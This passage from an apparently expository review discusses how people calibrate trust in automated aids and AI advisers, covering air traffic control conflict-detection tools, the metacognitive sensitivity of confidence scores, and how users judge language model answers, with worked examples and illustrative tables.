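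Ratings of the aid's performance followed the same pattern. On a ten-point scale, the trained group's average rating rose from 4.03 in the unreliable scenarios to 7.19 in the reliable ones, while the untrained group's rose only from 4.75 to 5.46. The trained participants knew in advance which scenarios were supposed to be bad and rated the aid before seeing the scores, so they may partly have repeated what they learned from the slides.

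The rerouting scores do not have this problem. The groups' overall scores did not differ significantly, but the trained group scored significantly higher when the other two tasks were demanding. The groups did equally well when those tasks were light. Woroch and colleagues explain that participants with time to spare could examine the routes themselves, while busy participants benefited from knowing whether they could count on the aid.

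When participants were asked at the end how much they trusted the aid overall, the groups did not differ significantly either (6.25 for the trained group and 4.88 for the others). They had differed clearly in the ratings they gave after each scenario.

The method of teaching may matter less than the content, although the evidence for this is weak. Woroch and Zingale (2019), in *Traffic Flow Management (TFM) Tools*, gave eight more people the same information on slides, without the hands-on exercises used in the first experiment. They found no evidence that the exercises had improved performance, except in the first practice scenario. With eight people in each group, however, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about one and a half standard deviations.

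### Showing the situation on the display

Lee and See recommend that training cover how situations affect what the automation can do. They also recommend that displays show how past performance depends on the situation, reveal the current situation, and help users classify it.

A conflict-detection program might show its past performance with messages such as "both aircraft on plan: right in 190 of 200 cases" and "one aircraft off plan: right in 12 of 20 cases". Lee and See offer indirect evidence for such displays. In a 1996 experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin, the brightness of each source of information showed its reliability, and participants gave more weight to the reliable sources. That display had a similar purpose, but it showed differences between sources rather than between situations.

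Exact percentages can mislead people about what to do. Woroch and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was right. If an aid is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and a user agrees with a random 80% of its answers, she is right only

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the time. If she has no other information, she would do better to agree every time. Woroch and colleagues therefore told their trained participants when the aid would be reliable without giving them percentages. A display could do the same by marking a situation as one where the user should check the result.

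Revealing the situation means showing whatever affects the program's reliability. A conflict detection program could highlight aircraft that have left their flight plans and show the age of the wind forecast. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, used a display like this in a task where people searched aerial images for a target. Participants could get an immediate hint from an automated assistant, which was right 70% of the time, or wait five seconds for one from a human commander who was always right. Before they chose, a window showed them how many sensors the assistant had, how old its data were, or both.

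Lebiere and colleagues used a computer model of memory to explain how people learn from such cues. In the model, a person stores each experience as a combination of the situation, the choice she made and the outcome. She expects a new case to turn out as similar past cases did, giving more weight to recent and frequent experiences. The model's choices about when to rely on the assistant closely matched those of human participants.

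A simplified version shows why it helps to make situations look different. Suppose a controller has seen 100 cases with both aircraft on plan, of which the program got 95 right, and ten with one aircraft off plan, of which it got six right. Now another aircraft leaves its plan. If she draws only on the off-plan cases, she expects the program to be right 60% of the time. If she doesn't notice the difference, she expects 92%. If she partly notices it, and gives each on-plan case a tenth of the weight of an off-plan one, she expects (9.5 + 6) / (10 + 10), or about 78%. Because she has seen so many more on-plan cases, even slight confusion between the situations makes her trust the program much too highly.

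The best number of recommendations to offer may also depend on the situation. When the rerouting aid was reliable, participants scored higher with one recommendation than with three. Woroch and colleagues suggest offering several when an aid is less reliable, but in that condition scores with one and three did not differ significantly.

In 2004, Lee and See knew of no research on how to combine a display of a system's state with a display of what its automation could do. The laboratory evidence for training is more direct than the evidence for either kind of display.

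### An evaluation cell by cell

Lee and See also recommend evaluating trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity, and they consider the last two especially critical when an aid's performance depends heavily on context. They don't describe a procedure for this evaluation, but one follows fairly naturally from the definitions.

The evaluator begins with a table with a cell for every combination of function and situation. A situation belongs in the table if it changes how well the aid works and users could recognise it before they decide. Asking why the aid failed in the past can help. Lee and See cite a 2001 study by Bisantz and Seong in which failures due to sabotage affected trust differently from hardware or software failures, so two causes with the same error rate may need separate cells.

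The overall percentage of correct judgements is a poor measure of a conflict-warning program's capability, because conflicts are rare. If 2% of aircraft pairs were in conflict, a program that never gave a warning would be right 98% of the time. Evaluators can avoid this problem by including a conflict in half of the test cases, or by counting misses and false alarms separately.

Users then work through cases from every cell, and the evaluator records both their trust and their reliance. EATMP's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), from a European air traffic management programme, presents SATI, a measure of controllers' trust in computer-assistance tools. SATI could supplement a short rating in each cell, since filling in a whole questionnaire six times per session would be tedious. Hunt found that controllers' trust was distinct from their strategies of reliance, which is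 a reason to measure both. If the tool advises speeds, the evaluator can measure reliance without asking controllers, by comparing the advised speed with the speed the controller gave the pilot.

The invented results below are for an aid that warns of conflicts and suggests manoeuvres to avoid them. Trust and accuracy are on the same percentage scale. The last column shows how often controllers accepted the aid's output without making their own judgement.

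| Function and situation | Share of cases for that function | Aid right | Controllers right alone | Trust | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings, aircraft on plan | 70% | 95% | 80% | 88 | 90% |
| Warnings, wind forecast wrong | 20% | 85% | 80% | 86 | 88% |
| Warnings, aircraft off plan | 10% | 60% | 75% | 70 | 40% |
| Manoeuvres, aircraft on plan | 70% | 80% | 75% | 86 | 88% |
| Manoeuvres, wind forecast wrong | 20% | 60% | 75% | 84 | 86% |
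| Manoeuvres, aircraft off plan | 10% | 55% | 75% | 69 | 38% |

If controllers use the two functions equally often, the aid is right 81.5% of the time overall and average trust is about 85, so someone who looked only at these averages would find little wrong.

Within each situation, controllers' trust shows low functional specificity. The warnings are better than the manoeuvres by 15, 25 and 5 points in the three situations, but controllers trust the warnings only 1 or 2 points more.

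Comparing situations within each function shows two different problems with resolution. When an aircraft leaves its plan, the aid's accuracy drops by 35 points for warnings and 25 for manoeuvres, but trust drops by only 18 and 17. Controllers know that the aid is worse in this situation but underestimate how much worse. When the wind forecast is wrong, accuracy drops by 10 and 20 points, but trust drops by only 2 for both functions. Either controllers don't know that wind affects the aid, or they can't tell that the forecast is wrong. Wind is a bigger problem for manoeuvres, which shows in the correlation between trust and accuracy (0.98 for warnings and 0.73 for manoeuvres) but not in the slope (0.54 and 0.51).

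Controllers lose the most accuracy during manoeuvres with a wrong wind forecast, even after allowing for how often each situation occurs. The reliance column shows that they accept 86% of the aid's suggestions there, although they would do better alone. They are right about 62% of the time and could be right 75% of the time. When an aircraft is off its plan, controllers also trust the aid too much, by 10 to 14 points, but this matters less because they still trust their own judgement more and usually decide for themselves.

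Designers could therefore put a caution next to the suggested manoeuvre when the winds that aircraft report differ from the forecast, and trainers could explain why the difference matters. A general lecture about overtrust might do harm, because controllers already trust the warnings 7 points too little when aircraft are on plan.

### Rare cases, late recognition and extra work

The cells that matter most are often those with the fewest cases. If an evaluator has seen 20 off-plan cases and the aid is really right 60% of the time, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 11 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 96 cases, or about 960 decisions recorded in ordinary use if one case in ten is off plan. Even an aid that has been right 20 times in a row could have an error rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Simulation can supply more cases, but only of situations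 that somebody has thought of. Splitting the cells further, by workload or by type of aircraft, leaves even fewer cases in each.

Users also have to recognise the situation in time. Take the conflict warnings again, and suppose that one case in ten is off plan and the rest are ordinary. A controller who works alone gains 15 points of accuracy in an off-plan case and loses 15 in an ordinary one. Compared with always accepting the aid's output, her overall gain in percentage points is

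0.1 × *d* × 15 − 0.9 × *f* × 15,

where *d* is the share of off-plan cases that she recognises and *f* is the share of ordinary cases that she mistakes for them. If she recognises 90% of the off-plan cases but also makes this mistake in 10% of the ordinary ones, she gains nothing. The rarer the bad situation, the fewer false recognitions she can afford. An aid that attaches a confidence score to each recommendation could spare her some of this work, if its scores are good.

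A display of the situation can mislead people about an aid's reliability. Lebiere and colleagues point out that an adversary could remove the cues that people use to judge an aid, or degrade the aid while leaving the cues unchanged. People could also be misled without an adversary, for example if a display correctly showed the age of a wind forecast that had been bad from the start.

Finally, selective trust creates work for the operator. A controller who stops relying on the conflict warnings when aircraft deviate from their flight plans has to look for conflicts herself, probably when she is already busy. If she rushes, she could be less accurate than the aid, even in the situations where it is least reliable. Reading a display also takes time, and Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Entin, Entin and Serfaty as evidence that the amount of supporting information has to fit the time available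 for the decision. Training has the advantage that controllers do the learning before their shift begins.

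## Trust in single recommendations from AI advisers

A controller may know that her conflict-detection program is right only 60% of the time when an aircraft leaves its flight plan, but not know which of those judgements are right. She then has to trust them all equally. Recent research on AI-assisted decisions examines whether people trust individual recommendations that are right more than those that are wrong.

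For a single recommendation, capability has only two levels, right and wrong. The area under the ROC curve measures how well trust distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones, from 0.5 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Even user A, who knew exactly how reliable the luggage program was with each kind of bag, reached only 0.67.

### The adviser's sensitivity and the user's discrimination

Many AI programs can attach a confidence score to each recommendation. An adviser's metacognitive sensitivity is how well these scores separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The user's discrimination is how well her own trust does the same.

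Suppose an adviser makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, and labels each one as high or low confidence.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 50 | 5 |
| Low confidence | 30 | 15 |

The labels have an ROC area of 0.69. A user who sees only the labels and always trusts high-confidence advice more also scores 0.69. She can't score higher because she can't tell the five wrong recommendations in the top row from the 50 right ones. If she follows the labels half the time and otherwise sets her trust at random, she scores 0.59.

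A user can exceed this limit if she has other information. If she recognises that ten of the 15 wrong low-confidence recommendations are impossible, her ROC area rises to 0.78. Poor discrimination may therefore come from uninformative scores or from the user's failure to use informative ones. To find out which, a researcher has to measure both the scores and the user's trust.

Sensitivity also differs from calibration. An adviser that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its sensitivity is 0.5. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that engineers can often correct calibration afterwards by rescaling the confidence scores. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so improving sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training.

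### When a less accurate adviser helps more

Li and Steyvers used signal detection theory to calculate how much a user benefits from an adviser's sensitivity. In the simplest version of their model, a user working alone is right a fixed proportion *h* of the time, and the adviser is right a proportion *m* of the time. The adviser's confidence scores, transformed to an unbounded scale, are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for right and wrong answers, but a higher mean for right ones. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is *d*. The area under the ROC curve for the scores is Φ(*d* / √2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

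The user follows the adviser whenever its score implies that it is more likely to be right than she is. Otherwise she keeps her own answer. Her final accuracy is then

*m*[1 − Φ(*r*)] + *h*[*m*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *m*)Φ(*r* + *d*)],

where

*r* = (logit *h* − logit *m*) / *d* − *d*/2

and logit *p* means ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Φ(*r*) is the share of right advice that she rejects, and Φ(*r* + *d*) is the share of wrong advice that she rejects. The first part of the formula counts the right advice she accepts, and the rest counts the cases she decides correctly herself.

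A user who is right 70% of the time alone can choose between two advisers. Adviser P is right 80% of the time, but its scores have a *d* of 0.5 (an ROC area of 0.64). Adviser Q is right 70% of the time, and its scores have a *d* of 2 (an ROC area of 0.92). With Q, the two logits cancel and *r* is −1, so she rejects 16% of the right advice and 84% of the wrong advice. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 cases, rounded to whole numbers.

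| | With adviser P | With adviser Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts | 726 | 589 |
| Wrong advice she accepts | 159 | 48 |
| Cases she decides herself | 114 | 363 |
| Of these, cases she gets right | 80 | 254 |
| Total right | 806 | 843 |

She does better with Q, although Q is less accurate than P and no more accurate than she is. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario. P's scores add less than one percentage point to the accuracy she would get by always following P.

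Q's advantage over P depends on the user's own ability, because she has to rely on her own judgment when Q is unsure. The two advisers are about equally useful to someone who is right 57% of the time alone. Someone who is right 40% of the time alone would reach 80% accuracy with P and only 76% with Q.

Li and Steyvers conclude that inversions disappear when the user performs at chance, because she should then always follow the adviser. But their example of chance is an accuracy of 1%, whereas guessing among four options gives 25%, and the formula still allows small inversions at that level. A guesser would reach 72.6% with Q, but less with an adviser that is right 71% of the time and has P's sensitivity.

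The model assumes the user has learned what each score means, so the adviser's calibration doesn't affect the result. It also assumes her accuracy is the same whatever the adviser's score, although cases that are hard for the adviser may be hard for her too. If she is right only 50% of the time when Q's confidence is low, her accuracy with Q is at most about 78%, and she would do better to follow P every time.

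### The experiment with five advisers

Li and Steyvers tested the model with 110 people, who watched three-second animations of coloured dots and picked the most common of four colours. They gave an answer, saw a simulated adviser's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. Each person had one of five advisers for 100 trials and learned the correct answer after every trial. The last column shows the formula's result for each group's average accuracy before advice.

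| Adviser's accuracy | ROC area of its confidence | Participants before advice | Participants after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With accuracy fixed at 66%, more sensitive advisers helped significantly more. The adviser that was right only 55% of the time helped significantly more than the three 66% advisers with ROC areas of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89, which confirms that inversions can happen with real users. Participants came within a few points of the formula in every group. People can exceed the formula because it ignores their knowledge of which of their own answers are doubtful.

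These conditions favoured sensitivity. Participants received feedback after every trial, so they could learn what the scores meant, and an ROC area of 0.99 is far higher than that of the language models in the next experiment. Accurate models also tend to have more informative confidence. Among 102 versions of language models that took a reading-comprehension test, the correlation between accuracy and sensitivity was 0.84. Users of real advisers may therefore seldom face a choice as stark as the one between P and Q.

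An earlier version of the model also fitted data on image classification. For *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers formed 4,000 pairs, each with one person and one image classifier. The earlier version's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the pairs' accuracy. However, a statistical rule was used to choose between the two answers in each pair, so this result does not show how well people use confidence scores.

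### What users infer from a language model's wording

People who ask a language model a question usually see an answer and an explanation, but no confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence users formed from the text alone. They calculated internal confidence from the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers. Across all the experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers by estimating the probability that each was right.

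In the first experiments, 122 participants read the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and type of question | ROC area of the model's confidence | ROC area of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had information that would have helped users tell right answers from wrong ones, but the explanations conveyed little of it. Steyvers and colleagues call this a discrimination gap. They selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the figures may not hold for an ordinary mix of questions. The models are also old, and the gap may be different for newer ones.

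The other 179 people read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered participants' confidence. Longer explanations raised it but didn't help them discriminate between correct and incorrect answers. The average ROC area was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and a phrase about certainty.

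Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses to explanations whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Users' calibration and discrimination both improved in this subset. This is promising, but the researchers selected these responses after the experiment. No participant used an adviser whose wording consistently matched its confidence, or had a chance to learn that the wording was informative.

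Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also answered the questions themselves. Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved their discrimination but did not make their answers more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to participants' lack of independent knowledge. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

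Li and Steyvers's formula suggests that there was little to gain. GPT-3.5 was right on 52% of the questions that participants saw. Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research in which people without specialist knowledge scored 35% on similar questions. An ideal user with that level of knowledge would score only about 55%, even if she saw GPT-3.5's internal confidence directly.

### Confidence labels that help and labels that mislead

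People can rely on confidence scores even when the scores are uninformative. Doyeon Lee and colleagues write that users often trust an AI system more when its confidence is high, even if its information is inaccurate.

Their article argues for measuring metacognitive sensitivity and offers a framework for future tests, drawing on research into joint decisions about what people see. In a well-known 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, pairs of people judged which of six images had the highest contrast and discussed their disagreements. Pairs did better than either member alone only when the two were about equally accurate, and their joint decisions fitted a model that weights each person's view by that person's confidence.

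Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), tested what happens when advice comes with misleading confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, saw a suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions and made half of them right. In eight puzzles, right suggestions were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low. In seven, the labels were reversed, and in five, the confidence was medium.

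Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where confidence matched the correctness of the advice, and by only 2 points where it didn't. Fregosi and colleagues call these cases calibrated and miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of a series of recommendations, and a perfectly calibrated series can include a wrong answer given with high confidence. The researchers varied something closer to metacognitive sensitivity, as they partly acknowledge when they equate miscalibrated scores with poor sensitivity.

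A participant could produce this difference without being able to tell good confidence labels from bad ones, by accepting all high-confidence advice and rejecting all low-confidence advice. She would then accept right advice and reject wrong advice when the labels matched whether the advice was right, and do the reverse when they didn't. The loss from mismatched labels would be small, because people in a pilot study solved only about 26% of such puzzles alone, so wrong advice usually replaced one wrong answer with another.

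The results for automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong advice, fit this explanation. The researchers' index compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. The index was 0.46 for both miscalibrated and high-confidence advice, and 0.14 for both calibrated and low-confidence advice. The figures match because the index includes only wrong advice, and wrong advice was miscalibrated exactly when its confidence was high. The apparent effect of calibration on automation bias is therefore the effect of the confidence label.

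Participants rated the calibrated advice as slightly more useful than the miscalibrated advice (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed whether the advice's confidence matched its correctness. However, the two kinds of advice came with different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so the puzzles could explain such a small difference. Ratings differed much more between high-confidence and low-confidence advice (2.48 compared with 1.87).

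Higher accuracy after advice doesn't prove that users can tell good advice from bad either. In the experiment with the dots, participants gained 10 points from an adviser whose confidence was useless, because the adviser was more accurate than they were. In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) found a similar pattern when 159 people predicted incomes with or without AI help. Both kinds of help improved accuracy, but Cau and Spano attribute the gains to excessive agreement with the AI rather than critical assessment of its advice.

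Lee and See's terms rarely appear in this research. Li and Steyvers connect metacognitive sensitivity with Murphy's resolution, which is a different idea from Lee and See's. Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Fregosi and colleagues cite Lee and See's 2004 review. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) cites it, but for the importance of calibration. None of the six experiments and surveys that Fike and colleagues reviewed formally analyzed how well people's forecasts matched performance.

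Treating users' discrimination as a form of resolution is therefore an interpretation. It fits the precision reading well, since both concern whether more trust goes with better performance. Lee and See's three terms describe a person's trust, so none of them corresponds to the adviser's sensitivity. That sensitivity is closer to their idea of trustable automation, whose capability people can judge.

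### Trust in a model with no labelled parts

A language model may correct grammar, explain a contract and plan a journey through the same text box. It has no labelled components that users could trust to different degrees. For their trust to have functional specificity, users must decide for themselves which tasks belong together and how well success at one predicts success at another.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to its performance on another. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law and logical puzzles.

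For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore looked for pairs that did lead people to change it, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict these changes. It predicted that people were more likely to change their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%). For example, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to affect expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television comedy was unlikely to affect expectations about arithmetic.

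These expectations are sensible for people but can be wrong for language models. Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly calculated an economic quantity but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also tracked one player's position in a description of a football match but failed on an almost identical question about another player. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes related research by Dreyfuss and Raux, who found that people apply human ideas of difficulty to language models. Someone who does this may trust a model most on the tasks people find easiest, which may not be the tasks it does most reliably.

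People can get more wrong answers from a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tests both on arithmetic may correctly use the weaker model only for arithmetic, but assume that the stronger one can do all mathematics. If she asks the stronger model the same number of questions in each of the three subjects, it is right only two-thirds of the time, while the weaker model is always right on the questions she gives it. Whether she is worse off with the stronger model depends on how harmful its mistakes are, because it also correctly answers some questions that the weaker one can't.

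Vafa and colleagues compared how well the performance of eight models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 matched them best when users needed to be only 50% confident before using a model, but worst when they needed to be 99% confident. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal is modest. At the 99% level, the measure depends almost entirely on how confident people would be in a model on the questions it gets wrong. This confidence was about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for the best-scoring model, Alpaca. These figures are also BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing each model's answers. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since all eight models are old and people's expectations may have changed with experience, but the method is still useful for testing newer models.

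More recent evidence suggests that trust carries over between tasks more than these judgements about single answers implied. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people whose belief in an AI system was 10 points higher after one task started the next with a belief about 3 to 4 points higher, even if the two tasks were unrelated. The paper's interpretation is that people form one overall picture of the system, but part of the link could also come from people who give high ratings to everything.

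The two findings are compatible because one answer to an unrelated question is weak evidence, and a whole task gives a person much more experience to carry over. Some carry-over may also be reasonable with a real general-purpose model, because the same training produced all its abilities. The spread in the earlier example of a careful or careless maker was 36%, similar to the 30% to 40% here, but a user of a language model rarely knows how closely its abilities are connected.

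The 2026 paper recommends showing how reliable the system is in each domain and presenting different tasks separately. This would give users something like the labelled components of older automation.

Confidence scores for each answer don't remove the need for functional specificity. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about grammar and 100 about contract law, with these scores:

| Task | Share of answers right | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
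|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 95% | 80 | 70 |
| Contract law | 60% | 95 | 85 |

Within each task, the scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. But a user who applies the same standard to both tasks will trust the wrong legal answers more than the right grammar answers. Across all 200 answers, the ROC area of her trust is 0.46, slightly worse than chance. If she learns to subtract 20 points from every legal score, the area rises to 1.
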